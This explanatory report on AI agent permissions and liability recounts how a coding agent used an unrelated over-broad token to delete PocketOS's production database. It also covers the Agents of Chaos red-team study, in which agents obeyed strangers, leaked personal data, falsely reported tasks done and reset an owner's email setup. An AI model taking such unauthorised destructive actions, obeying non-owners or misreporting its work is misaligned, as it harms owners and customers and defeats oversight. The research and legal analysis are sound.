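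A token limits what the agent can do but usually does not record what the access is for. A token with the scope "read calendar" lets the agent find last week's train journey, but also lets it read the title of a medical appointment. Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or somebody cancels it. An over-broad token contributed to the loss of a database at the company PocketOS.

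*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither of the two usual ways of granting permission on smartphones suits agents. Approval at installation assumes that the developer knows what data the program will need. An agent works that out during the task, so the user must either approve almost everything in advance or accept that the agent will get stuck. Approval at each request works for an app that asks once for the phone's location, but an agent may need many pieces of data to make one booking, and people tire of constant prompts and pay less attention to them.

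### Can software predict what a user would allow?

Wu and colleagues proposed a third way, in which a separate program learns a user's preferences and answers permission requests for them. To test the idea, they asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary future assistant by each answering 20 questions about sharing data for tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. Participants could share each item of data once or always, or refuse it once or always. Five of the questions included data that the task did not need, and the researchers warned participants that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much.

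Participants agreed to permanently share 56% of the entertainment data but only 22% of the financial data. They often misjudged what a task required. No participant gave the right permission for every item, and sharing unneeded data was much more common than withholding necessary data. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when the assistant requested it and they believed it was necessary.

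The researchers then combined two methods to predict participants' decisions. A language model received a participant's past decisions and details such as age group and attitude to privacy. A second program looked for other participants who had made similar decisions and gave the language model its highest-confidence recommendations. On questions not in its training data, the combined system predicted the participant's decision correctly 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% without any past decisions from that participant and 77.7% with a history of one to four questions.

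If the system decides 20 requests, each with the average error rate of 14.9%, it would make about three mistakes on average (20 × 0.149 = 2.98). If the errors are also independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is about 4% (0.851²⁰).

Participants had allowed about 69% of the requests in the test data and refused the rest. The system granted 15.2% of the requests they had refused, and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. If the 20 requests had the same mix, roughly one of the three mistakes would be an unwanted disclosure and two would be needless refusals.

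In practice, some people are harder to predict than others, so the errors are not independent. The system made no mistakes for 12.7% of participants, while its average accuracy for the least predictable fifth was 69.7%. Users would still see about three mistakes in 20 on average, but more than 4% of them would see none, and others would see six or more.

Letting the system decide only when it was highly confident raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it then answered only about a quarter of the requests. Out of 20 requests, it would decide about five, with a 75% chance of getting all five right, again assuming that errors are independent. The user would have to answer the other 15, which brings back much of the interruption that the system was meant to remove.

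Even these figures may overstate how well the system would work in everyday use. The test included only decisions to always share or always refuse, and left out cases where participants wanted to be asked again, which may well be harder. The system also learns to copy people's decisions, including their mistakes about what a task requires.

### Permission for one task at a time

An employee may be willing to share data with a company agent but have no authority to release it, because the data may belong to the employer or a customer. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes a design that starts from the employee's role and the task.

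In this design, the company first sets a maximum list of permissions for each department. When an employee gives the agent a task, a separate program reads the request and predicts which of those permissions the task needs. A filter then removes dangerous combinations. The agent receives only the remaining permissions and cannot request more from the prediction program.

For example, an engineer asks an agent to summarise a page on the company's internal wiki. The engineering department's list allows twelve other tools, including some for reading code and databases, but the agent is permitted only to read the wiki. If a different task seemed to require both reading a database and emailing someone outside the company, the filter would remove permission to send the email. Removing it protects against prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions, such as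 an order to send customer records to a stranger.

The prediction program is the weakest part because it reads ordinary language. Someone who can tamper with the wording of a task may trick it into granting more access, though it can never exceed the department's maximum or grant a forbidden combination. Noyan also assumes that a task stays the same once it starts, but an agent often discovers halfway through that it needs another source. Even without a credential, an agent may break in, as Alice's agent did to the cloud provider's servers in the Singapore working group's hypothetical case.

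Noyan has not yet tested how well the design works. The paper provides 600 invented requests from employees of a fictional software company, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needs. The first version had 46 cases where a task needed a permission that the employee's department lacked. Revising both the requests and the company's policy reduced that number to three. Because the company and its tasks are invented, the numbers are weak evidence about real firms, but they illustrate how easily a sensible-looking policy can block ordinary work.

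### Who decides why the data is used?

Organisations that handle personal data have legal duties, even when an agent has a token to access the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and an organisation that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. If an online pharmacy uses another firm's agent to answer complaints, the pharmacy is normally the controller and the firm that provides the agent is the processor.

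The pharmacy needs a lawful basis for using the data. It must also tell customers how it uses the data and limit that use to what the purpose requires. The provider must keep the data secure and follow the pharmacy's documented instructions. It also needs the pharmacy's authorisation before it passes the work to another processor, which could be a company whose agent takes on part of the task.

In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted guidelines on the roles of controller and processor. Under the guidelines, an organisation's role depends on what it actually decides, whatever the contract calls it. A processor may choose practical details, such as which software to use. The controller must decide the purpose and the essential points, including whose data to use, what types, for how long, and who may receive it.

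An agent can make some of those essential choices while it works. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel, and the agent reads her past prescriptions and sends them to an outside fraud-detection service. It has chosen a new type of data and a new recipient. Only a person or an organisation can be a controller or processor, so the law has to attribute the agent's choice to one of them. If the pharmacy's instructions were broad enough to allow the choice, it was arguably the pharmacy's. If not, the provider may have exceeded them, and the GDPR treats a processor that decides the purpose and means of a use as the controller for that use. An instruction such as "resolve the complaint" makes it hard to tell which has happened.

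A provider that keeps the conversations to train its own models is pursuing its own purpose, so it is a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis.

The roles also affect who pays compensation. A controller involved in unlawful use of personal data is liable for the resulting damage. A processor is liable only if it broke one of the GDPR's duties for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If the customer can show that both companies were partly responsible for the damage, she can claim the full amount from either one, without first working out whether the fault lay in the pharmacy's instructions or the provider's agent. The two companies then divide the cost between themselves.

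### Bank data and the unfinished duty to share

Sometimes the law requires the holder of data to release it. Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give consumers their transaction data on request, subject to rules made by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's final rule, *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), extended this to third parties that the consumer authorises. Under that rule, a customer could direct her bank to send her data to a budgeting service, and the bank could not charge for it. The service would have to make disclosures to her and accept limits on how it used the data.

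The CFPB cannot currently enforce that duty. Banking groups sued, and Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking* (2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finishes writing a new one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reports that the CFPB sent a proposed replacement for White House review in August 2026. Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026) explains that the review was still under way in October and that an appeals court had paused the challenges to the injunction. The CFPB had not published the text of the new proposal, and the 2024 rule has not been repealed.

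AI agents' access depends heavily on who may request data for a consumer. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) quotes the statute as including "agents, trustees, or representatives". "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another, so the word does not by itself give software any rights, and the company that runs the software would have to qualify. The 2024 rule let in any third party that met its conditions and had the consumer's authorisation. According to PYMNTS's *Court Halts CFPB’s Open Banking Rule as Banks, FinTechs Await Rewrite*, the Kentucky court thought the statute covered only the consumer or someone with duties like a trustee's, and excluded commercial third parties. If the new rule adopts that reading, a bank might be free to refuse a budgeting agent even when the customer has asked it to fetch her data.

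Fees could also keep agents out. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* describes an earlier law-firm report that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge for data requests beyond a free allowance. An agent that checks an account every hour would use up that allowance much faster than a person who checks once a week.

The federal rule covers only consumer accounts, so none of this would help a company whose agent needs the company's own bank records. Two bills introduced in New York in March 2026 would extend similar rights to small businesses and prohibit fees. According to Bloom Credit, both were still in committee in October.

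### Too little access or too much

Too little access mainly hurts the company that deploys the agent. Its staff must find and supply the missing information, or do the work themselves. The loss can be substantial. One level 2 company in the industry study reported that its code-review agents, which could search a database of internal documentation, cut the time needed to fix bugs from days or weeks to hours.

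Giving an agent too much access can harm people who had no say in the decision, such as customers whose records it sends to a stranger. The company can usually correct a needless refusal by granting permission a few minutes later, but it cannot undo a disclosure once the recipient has read the document, which is a reason to treat the two mistakes differently. The 20-request example had about two needless refusals for each unwanted disclosure. If a disclosure does more than about twice as much harm as a refusal, disclosures cause most of the total harm, and a stricter system would probably be worth some extra refusals.

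More access also brings less benefit when people cannot check what the agent does with it. All the level 2 companies in the industry study required human verification, and one safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate each code review. If those reviewers are already busy, giving the agent another database may only add to the work waiting for review. But Ersoz and colleagues suggest that agents could be more valuable working across companies, where access is now most limited. They present this as their own view, since the benefits in the studies they reviewed mostly stayed within single organisations.

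A company can test a limit on an agent's access before enforcing it. Noyan's design includes an observation mode, in which the agent keeps all the permissions on its department's list while the system records each use that it would have blocked. By reviewing those records, the company could see which restrictions would have stopped legitimate work and which permissions the agent never needed. The agent would still have broad access during the trial, so the company would be wise to start with data whose disclosure would do little harm.

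## The deleted PocketOS database: dividing a loss among four companies

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's production database, the live one that those businesses relied on. Four companies were involved. PocketOS deployed the agent, Cursor made it, and Anthropic developed its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, stored the database.

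### What the agent did

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day. The agent had been doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task.

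PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also let its holder delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume that held the production data with one request to Railway's API, the interface through which software gives Railway commands. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane called the reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

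The rules the agent quoted are more useful, because other people can check them. One prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so on a literal reading the rule did not cover deleting a cloud volume. Another rule, against guessing, was broad enough to cover the deletion. Crane says the rules matched Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own.

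### The missing backups

Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume appeared to have deleted them too. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

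Railway had another copy of PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer and that it recovered all of the data. PocketOS's ordinary backups had only looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard, because of how the API handled the deletion.

The companies described the speed of the recovery differently. Crane wrote that he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and that more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane later gave the same figure and praised Cooper for acting fast. Both accounts can be true if the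 half-hour began on Sunday, the day Crane announced the recovery, when PocketOS had already been without its data for more than a day.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and used an old part of the API. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. After the recovery, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that it had seen no statement from either company.

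### What each company could have prevented

*Old Law, New Tech*, a commentary on English law by the law firm Hausfeld, emphasises control when considering who is liable. Being involved in an incident does not by itself make a company liable.

PocketOS controlled where the agent ran and which files it could read. It could have kept credentials for live systems off that machine, though this would have inconvenienced its developers somewhat. It could also have kept a recent copy of the database with a second provider, for a storage fee and some setup work. Crane argues that Railway gave no warning of how powerful the token was. That is a good defence of how PocketOS handled the token, but it does little to excuse the lack of a recent separate backup, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deleted its backups.

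Railway controlled the tokens and the delete command. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose, while Crane says every token had full powers. They seem to have different limits in mind. Railway's narrower tokens were limited to a particular workspace, project or environment, but Crane wanted tokens limited to particular actions, such as managing domains. So even if PocketOS had chosen the narrowest token that could manage the live system's domains, that token might still have been able to delete the live volume.

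A delay would have been a more reliable precaution. Railway already held deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours, during which a customer could undo them. It extended the delay to the API within days of the incident, which suggests that the burden was modest. Crane wanted Railway to go further and require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. That would burden customers more, because many run automated scripts that need the API to carry out commands without a person present.

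Cursor made the software that turned the model's output into commands on PocketOS's computer. Cursor could have required a person to approve any request to delete something on an outside service, though this would have interrupted users more often. According to Crane, Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. He also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane does not say that PocketOS was using Plan Mode, so the acknowledgement matters mainly as evidence that Cursor knew its restrictions could fail.

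Anthropic had the least control over the circumstances, since it did not choose PocketOS's files or Railway's tokens. It could train its models to stop and ask when a credential fails, instead of using one they find elsewhere. This would help every product built on the models, but no developer can guarantee that the training will work every time, and an overcautious model would keep stopping at harmless obstacles.

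The delay and the separate backup look like the most worthwhile precautions, because either would have prevented most of the damage without anyone having to predict what the agent would do.

### What the contracts can settle

All four companies are American, so any dispute would probably fall under the law of a US state. English law is still a useful guide to how a court might divide the loss, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce analysed it in detail in its final statement on liability for AI harms, published on 7 July 2026. The statement is not binding, but Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group behind it, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

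Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that contract "will generally be the primary basis" for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. Here, the rental businesses probably have contracts with PocketOS, PocketOS with Railway and Cursor, and Cursor with Anthropic. If PocketOS used Claude only through Cursor, it may have no contract with Anthropic to enforce.

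PocketOS would have to identify a promise that each supplier broke. It could point to Railway's description of volume backups as a way to protect data, but Railway could point to the warning in its documentation. PocketOS could also rely on the guardrails Cursor advertised, but a court would have to decide whether the advertising had become part of the contract. Many commercial contracts contain a clause designed to exclude such statements.

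Even a supplier that broke its promise may owe little if its contract caps or excludes liability. A cap sets the most the supplier must pay, often based on the customer's fees, and an exclusion removes liability for whole types of loss, such as lost profits. In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may require a business that restricts liability through its own standard terms to show that the restriction is reasonable. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* explains that parties are more likely to negotiate performance levels and caps for bespoke AI systems than for off-the-shelf ones. The firm warns that a company using an off-the-shelf product for business-critical decisions may be seen as having caused its own loss.

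A&O Shearman's *AI liability* uses the term "squeezed middle" for an application developer that may owe its customers more than it can recover from the company that supplied its model. Cursor is in this position between PocketOS and Anthropic. PocketOS is too, if it has promised the rental businesses more than Railway and Cursor have promised PocketOS.

### Negligence along the supply chain

Negligence matters most where the parties have no contract, as with a rental business and Railway. But English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for protecting the claimant from it. A rental business that lost a weekend's income would struggle to show that Railway, which may never have heard of it, had taken on that responsibility.

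The taskforce distinguishes task-specific products from general-purpose models, and Cursor's agent has features of both. It is built to write software but can run almost any command to do so. The taskforce suggests that an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman recognise that this could discourage developers from fixing their products, but reply that leaving a known danger in place also creates legal risk, because it makes an injury more likely and could itself be a breach of duty.

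Although Claude is a general-purpose model, writing software is an obvious use of it, so Anthropic could hardly call this use unforeseeable. PocketOS would still have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty and that reasonable care in training or testing would have prevented the deletion.

Any of the suppliers might argue that the agent's unexpected decision was the real cause. The taskforce considered this kind of argument and thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that much depends on the system's capabilities and on how closely people supervised it, or should have.

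Railway would also have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, even though it neither developed nor deployed the agent. Crane says Railway was promoting a connection for AI agents the day before the incident, and Abdelwahab acknowledges that agents had been using the platform for some time. The 48-hour delay in the dashboard also suggests that Railway knew customers sometimes delete things by mistake.

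Causation is unusually simple in this case. English courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The stored token, the agent's request and the immediate deletion each pass this test, because removing any one of them would have saved PocketOS's database. PocketOS would therefore not need the more generous rule that the taskforce's final statement also discusses and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. Under that rule, when several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, a claimant may need to show only that a party "materially contributed to the damage".

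However, under the doctrine of contributory negligence, a court could reduce PocketOS's damages to reflect its own share of responsibility, though never to nothing. The taskforce gives the examples of a user who ignores a supplier's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, but PocketOS did have a warning about the backups.

### Whether existing law is enough

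The taskforce finds English law largely adequate because courts have adapted the same few doctrines to new technologies before. Courts can already hold the people and companies around an AI system liable in contract and negligence. The taskforce accepts that proving why an AI system acted as it did may be hard, but does not think this difficulty is unique to AI. If a defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences against it. Experts can also use simulations to test whether a different input or guardrail would have changed the result.

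The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) replied to the draft in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). It doubted that courts would necessarily be so accommodating, and argued that the uncertainty does harm because a law firm takes a large risk when it accepts a case it may be unable to prove. In one of its examples, a fridge catches fire after a software update. The owner still has the fridge but cannot access the software, so may be unable to find the defect. APIL also feared a "justice gap" if courts decided that behaviour an AI system had learned for itself broke the chain of causation back to its developers.

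APIL's members represent injured people and would benefit from easier claims, but others share the concern. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) quotes the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, who welcomed the taskforce's work and said it must become easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports a stronger criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, whose study of AI assistants found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms they cause.

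Part of this disagreement is about what "adequate" means. The taskforce set out to explain how a court would decide a case under current law, not to propose reforms. A court can reach a clear decision that leaves the victim with nothing. Freshfields quote the taskforce as saying that when nobody was at fault and no strict liability applies, usually "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

The statement is most convincing for a dispute like the one between PocketOS and Railway. They have a contract, and Crane could publish the agent's command and explanation a day after the deletion. It is less convincing for a rental business, which has neither a contract with the suppliers nor the records. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce acknowledges courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless tort law develops further.

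### A loss of $100,000

Crane's post did not give a figure for PocketOS's loss, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose the incident cost PocketOS $100,000 in staff time and refunds. Recovering the data would not cancel that loss. English courts generally allow a claimant the reasonable cost of limiting the damage, even if the work later proves unnecessary, so PocketOS could include the hours Crane spent rebuilding bookings.

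A court finds that PocketOS was 40% responsible, Railway 35% and Cursor 25%, and that Anthropic was not at fault. It reduces PocketOS's damages by 40%, to $60,000. Now suppose that Railway's contract caps its liability at $5,000 and Cursor's at $2,000, and that both caps are valid. A cap normally limits the final sum payable, so the court applies it after the reduction for shared fault.

| Who bears the loss | Without caps | With both caps |
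|---|---|---|
| Railway | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| Cursor | $25,000 | $2,000 |
| PocketOS | $40,000 | $93,000 |

The caps cost PocketOS $53,000, more than the $40,000 it lost through its own fault. With caps this low, the precise division of blame hardly matters, since PocketOS would still have recovered only $7,000 if the court had found it blameless.

Cursor could bear more than its share of the loss if Railway has a cap and Cursor does not. When two defendants are liable for the same damage, an English claimant can generally recover the full award from either, so PocketOS could collect all $60,000 from Cursor. Cursor could then ask Railway to contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But a limit Railway agreed with PocketOS before the incident would also limit Railway's contribution, so Cursor would get back at most $5,000. It would bear $55,000 of the loss, although the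 court had put its share at $25,000.

The example assumes that PocketOS's claims are for carelessness. If a supplier had instead broken an absolute promise, such as a guarantee to keep a recoverable copy, an English court would generally not reduce the damages for PocketOS's own fault, though the cap could still apply.

If the rental businesses had suffered the $100,000 loss instead, they would normally claim against PocketOS under their contracts. If those contracts capped PocketOS's total liability to them at $10,000, they would bear the other $90,000 between them, even though they had no say in where PocketOS kept its token or its backups.

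### What insurance adds

Insurance can pay for a loss that the law leaves with the victim. A policy that covers a company's own losses can pay for restoring data and for interrupted business without proof that anyone else was at fault. If PocketOS had such a policy and had to bear the first $10,000 itself (the excess), the insurer could pay $83,000 of the $93,000 left after the caps. The insurer could then usually take over PocketOS's claims against Railway and Cursor, but the same caps would limit what it could recover.

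A supplier's liability insurance would help PocketOS much less. Farrer & Co advise customers to ask whether an AI provider has insurance to back its promises, which is sensible if the provider is small and might be unable to pay. But liability insurance covers what the supplier legally owes, so if Railway owes $5,000, a policy worth millions does not increase that amount.

Whether PocketOS's own insurance policy would pay depends on its wording. The agent was PocketOS's tool and used a valid token, so a policy that covers only break-ins by outsiders might not apply. A policy that covers accidental deletion would be more likely to apply, unless it excluded losses caused by AI. A company that deploys agents should confirm with its insurer, before an incident, whether its policy covers losses caused by its own agents and claims by its customers.

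An insurer has good reason to ask about backups before it sells such cover. PocketOS got its data back because a copy survived elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work with it. An insurer could ask for proof that the company had recently restored its data from a separate backup, and for a list of the credentials its agents can reach. PocketOS would probably have left the domain token off that list, or described it as harmless, because Crane did not know what the token could do.

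## The Agents of Chaos experiment: who is morally responsible?

The four companies in the PocketOS case could settle who pays without agreeing on who is to blame. Blame is harder to assign when an agent, at someone else's request, harms the person it works for. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from an experiment in which researchers tried to make agents fail.

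### Six agents and twenty researchers

The team ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, which kept it away from anyone's personal files. The agents could run any command on these machines and rewrite their own instructions.

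Every agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions, so the owner was both its principal and its deployer. Anyone else who contacted it was a non-owner. Twenty AI researchers took part, and the team encouraged them to look for weaknesses.

Shapira and colleagues report eleven case studies, most of them failures. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another disclosed a fictional owner's Social Security number and bank account number. Two agents talked to each other for at least nine days, at their owner's expense. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. Five further cases went better. For example, agents refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored messages, and one agent warned another about a suspicious request both had received.

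The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen, and did not measure how often they do. The agents were also not very independent, because a person's message prompted most of what they did and the features meant to let them start tasks by themselves often failed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that obey the wrong person than about agents that act on their own initiative.

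### A secret and a lost email account

In Case Study 1, a non-owner called Natalie asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password that she had emailed to it. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, because nobody had finished setting up its email. After more requests, it mentioned resetting the whole account as a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, Ash asked her to confirm, and she approved again.

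Ash then deleted the email setup on its machine and lost access to its mail. Its owner, Chris, had known nothing about Natalie's request. He wrote "You broke my toy" and reinstalled the software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email Natalie wanted deleted when he opened the mailbox on the email provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues say in their discussion of responsibility that Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server". According to their account of the incident, the loss was smaller, since the mailbox survived and only the local setup had to be rebuilt.

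Ash asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, whereas Alice's agent in the Singapore working group's example did not. But Ash asked the person who wanted the reset and didn't check with the person it would harm.

Nobody behaved badly in the experiment itself. The team had invited Natalie to test the agents, and Chris had agreed to expose Ash to such tests. Blame becomes a real question if we suppose that the same events happened outside the laboratory, that Natalie was a stranger, and that Chris relied on Ash's email for his business.

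### What each party knew and controlled

Shapira and colleagues name five candidates for blame, including the agent. However, they use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, which excludes the agent.

| Party | Knew | Controlled | Could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natalie, the non-owner | That Ash belonged to someone else and the reset was drastic | Whether to keep asking and whether to confirm | That Ash would lose its email |
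| Chris, the owner | How much Ash could do, but nothing about the request | Ash's permissions, tools and contacts | That a stranger might persuade Ash to do something harmful |
| OpenClaw's developers | How their software told an agent who its owner was | The software's default settings and safeguards | That an agent might obey the wrong person |
| Moonshot AI | How it had trained the model, but not how Chris would use it | The model's training | That the model might sometimes comply too readily |

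Natalie had the most direct control. She could have stopped at any point, and as a stranger she had little excuse for twice approving the reset of someone else's email account. She could say that she only wanted to protect a password and took Ash's suggestion as a sign that the step was allowed. That might help her against any charge that depends on intent, but it does not show that she took care. She could have changed the password instead, which Ash never suggested.

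Chris could not have stopped the reset, so he can be blamed only for his earlier choices. In describing the set-up, Shapira and colleagues list Ash's unrestricted access among the team's own decisions, although they suggest at one point that OpenClaw's developers granted it. This access was sensible for an experiment on an isolated machine, but a business owner who gave an agent the same powers and let strangers write to it would be taking an obvious risk. A tool for deleting single messages would have removed the reason for the reset.

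OpenClaw's developers did not choose Ash's permissions or contacts. But their software identifies the owner to the model only in written instructions, and the model has no reliable way to check who is writing to it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents could take highly consequential actions but could not recognise when to defer to their owners. The developers could have required the owner to approve destructive commands through a channel that no one else could use.

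Moonshot is in much the same position as Anthropic was in the PocketOS case. Better training might have prevented the reset, but Moonshot had no say in who could contact Ash or what Ash could delete.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap long before agents like Ash existed. *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The instructions for an ordinary product transfer control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

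Machines that learn during use disrupt this arrangement, because their behaviour depends on what they learn after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible. He thinks it unrealistic for society to give up learning machines, so it must find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

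Part of this argument fits Ash. It kept files of memories and could rewrite its own instructions, so its behaviour depended on events that neither Moonshot nor OpenClaw's developers could follow. Matthias also points out that people often cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them. That applies to the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but Ash told Natalie what it would do and waited for an answer, so she did not have to predict its behaviour.

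Matthias looks for someone to blame among the people who make and operate a machine. This is reasonable for a lift, because a passenger cannot instruct it to dismantle itself. When an agent takes instructions from anyone, the person who gave the instruction may also be to blame.

He also narrows the gap considerably by allowing, in a footnote, that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. By the same reasoning, Chris may have been unable to predict the reset and still be to blame for giving an unpredictable agent the power to carry it out.

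### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of several problems. They call the one he identified the culpability gap, which arises when something goes wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The hypothetical version of Case Study 1 has no such gap, because Natalie has no good excuse and Chris has only a partial one.

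A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to one another why something happened, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis. Ash's case comes closer to this. Chris can read the whole exchange but cannot tell from it why the model offered a reset instead of suggesting a new password. A day later, Ash posted its version of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including the lesson "Nuclear options work", even though the email was still there. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, the post is weak evidence of what produced the decision.

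The public accountability gap concerns public bodies, which owe citizens an explanation of their decisions. If Ash had worked for a city council and deleted residents' complaints, officials might have had to get the explanation from a private supplier that was unwilling or unable to give one.

The active responsibility gap arises when people who build or use AI do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or know it but lack the skill or motivation to act on it. An owner who thinks of an agent as a toy may never ask what it could destroy. The gap does not rule out blame, because an owner who ought to have thought about the danger is still at fault for not doing so.

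Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that if people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They doubt that more explainable AI or new liability rules would be enough on their own. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines around the relevant human reasons and abilities. For Ash, that would at least mean referring a destructive request to Chris, with enough information and time for him to judge it.

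### Many hands

Culpability gaps can arise from the number of people involved as well as from learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that companies and bureaucracies have long had this problem of many hands, and that AI adds more contributors whose work is harder to understand. An automated car, for instance, may combine one firm's vehicle with another's software and a third's machine learning, trained partly on other people's driving.

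The reset had several contributors too. It might not have happened if Chris had limited Ash's permissions, if Ash had been able to delete one message, if the model had refused, or if Natalie had said no. But the need for several contributions does not by itself remove anyone's blame. If two people push a stranger's car into a river, neither can escape blame by pointing out that the other's help was essential. Having many contributors makes blame hard to assign when each contribution is small and looks innocent, or when nobody can trace the contributions. Here there were only a few, and the researchers could trace them through the messages.

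In another of the eleven cases, an agent passed a non-owner's harmful instructions to a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had then damaged its owner's files, the cause would have been harder to trace, because the owner might not control the first agent or have its records.

### The nearest human

When responsibility is hard to trace, the person closest to the accident may get too much of it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

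One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Instruments misled the operators, who thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct reading of an important water level, and managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks because they did not want to shut down the reactor.

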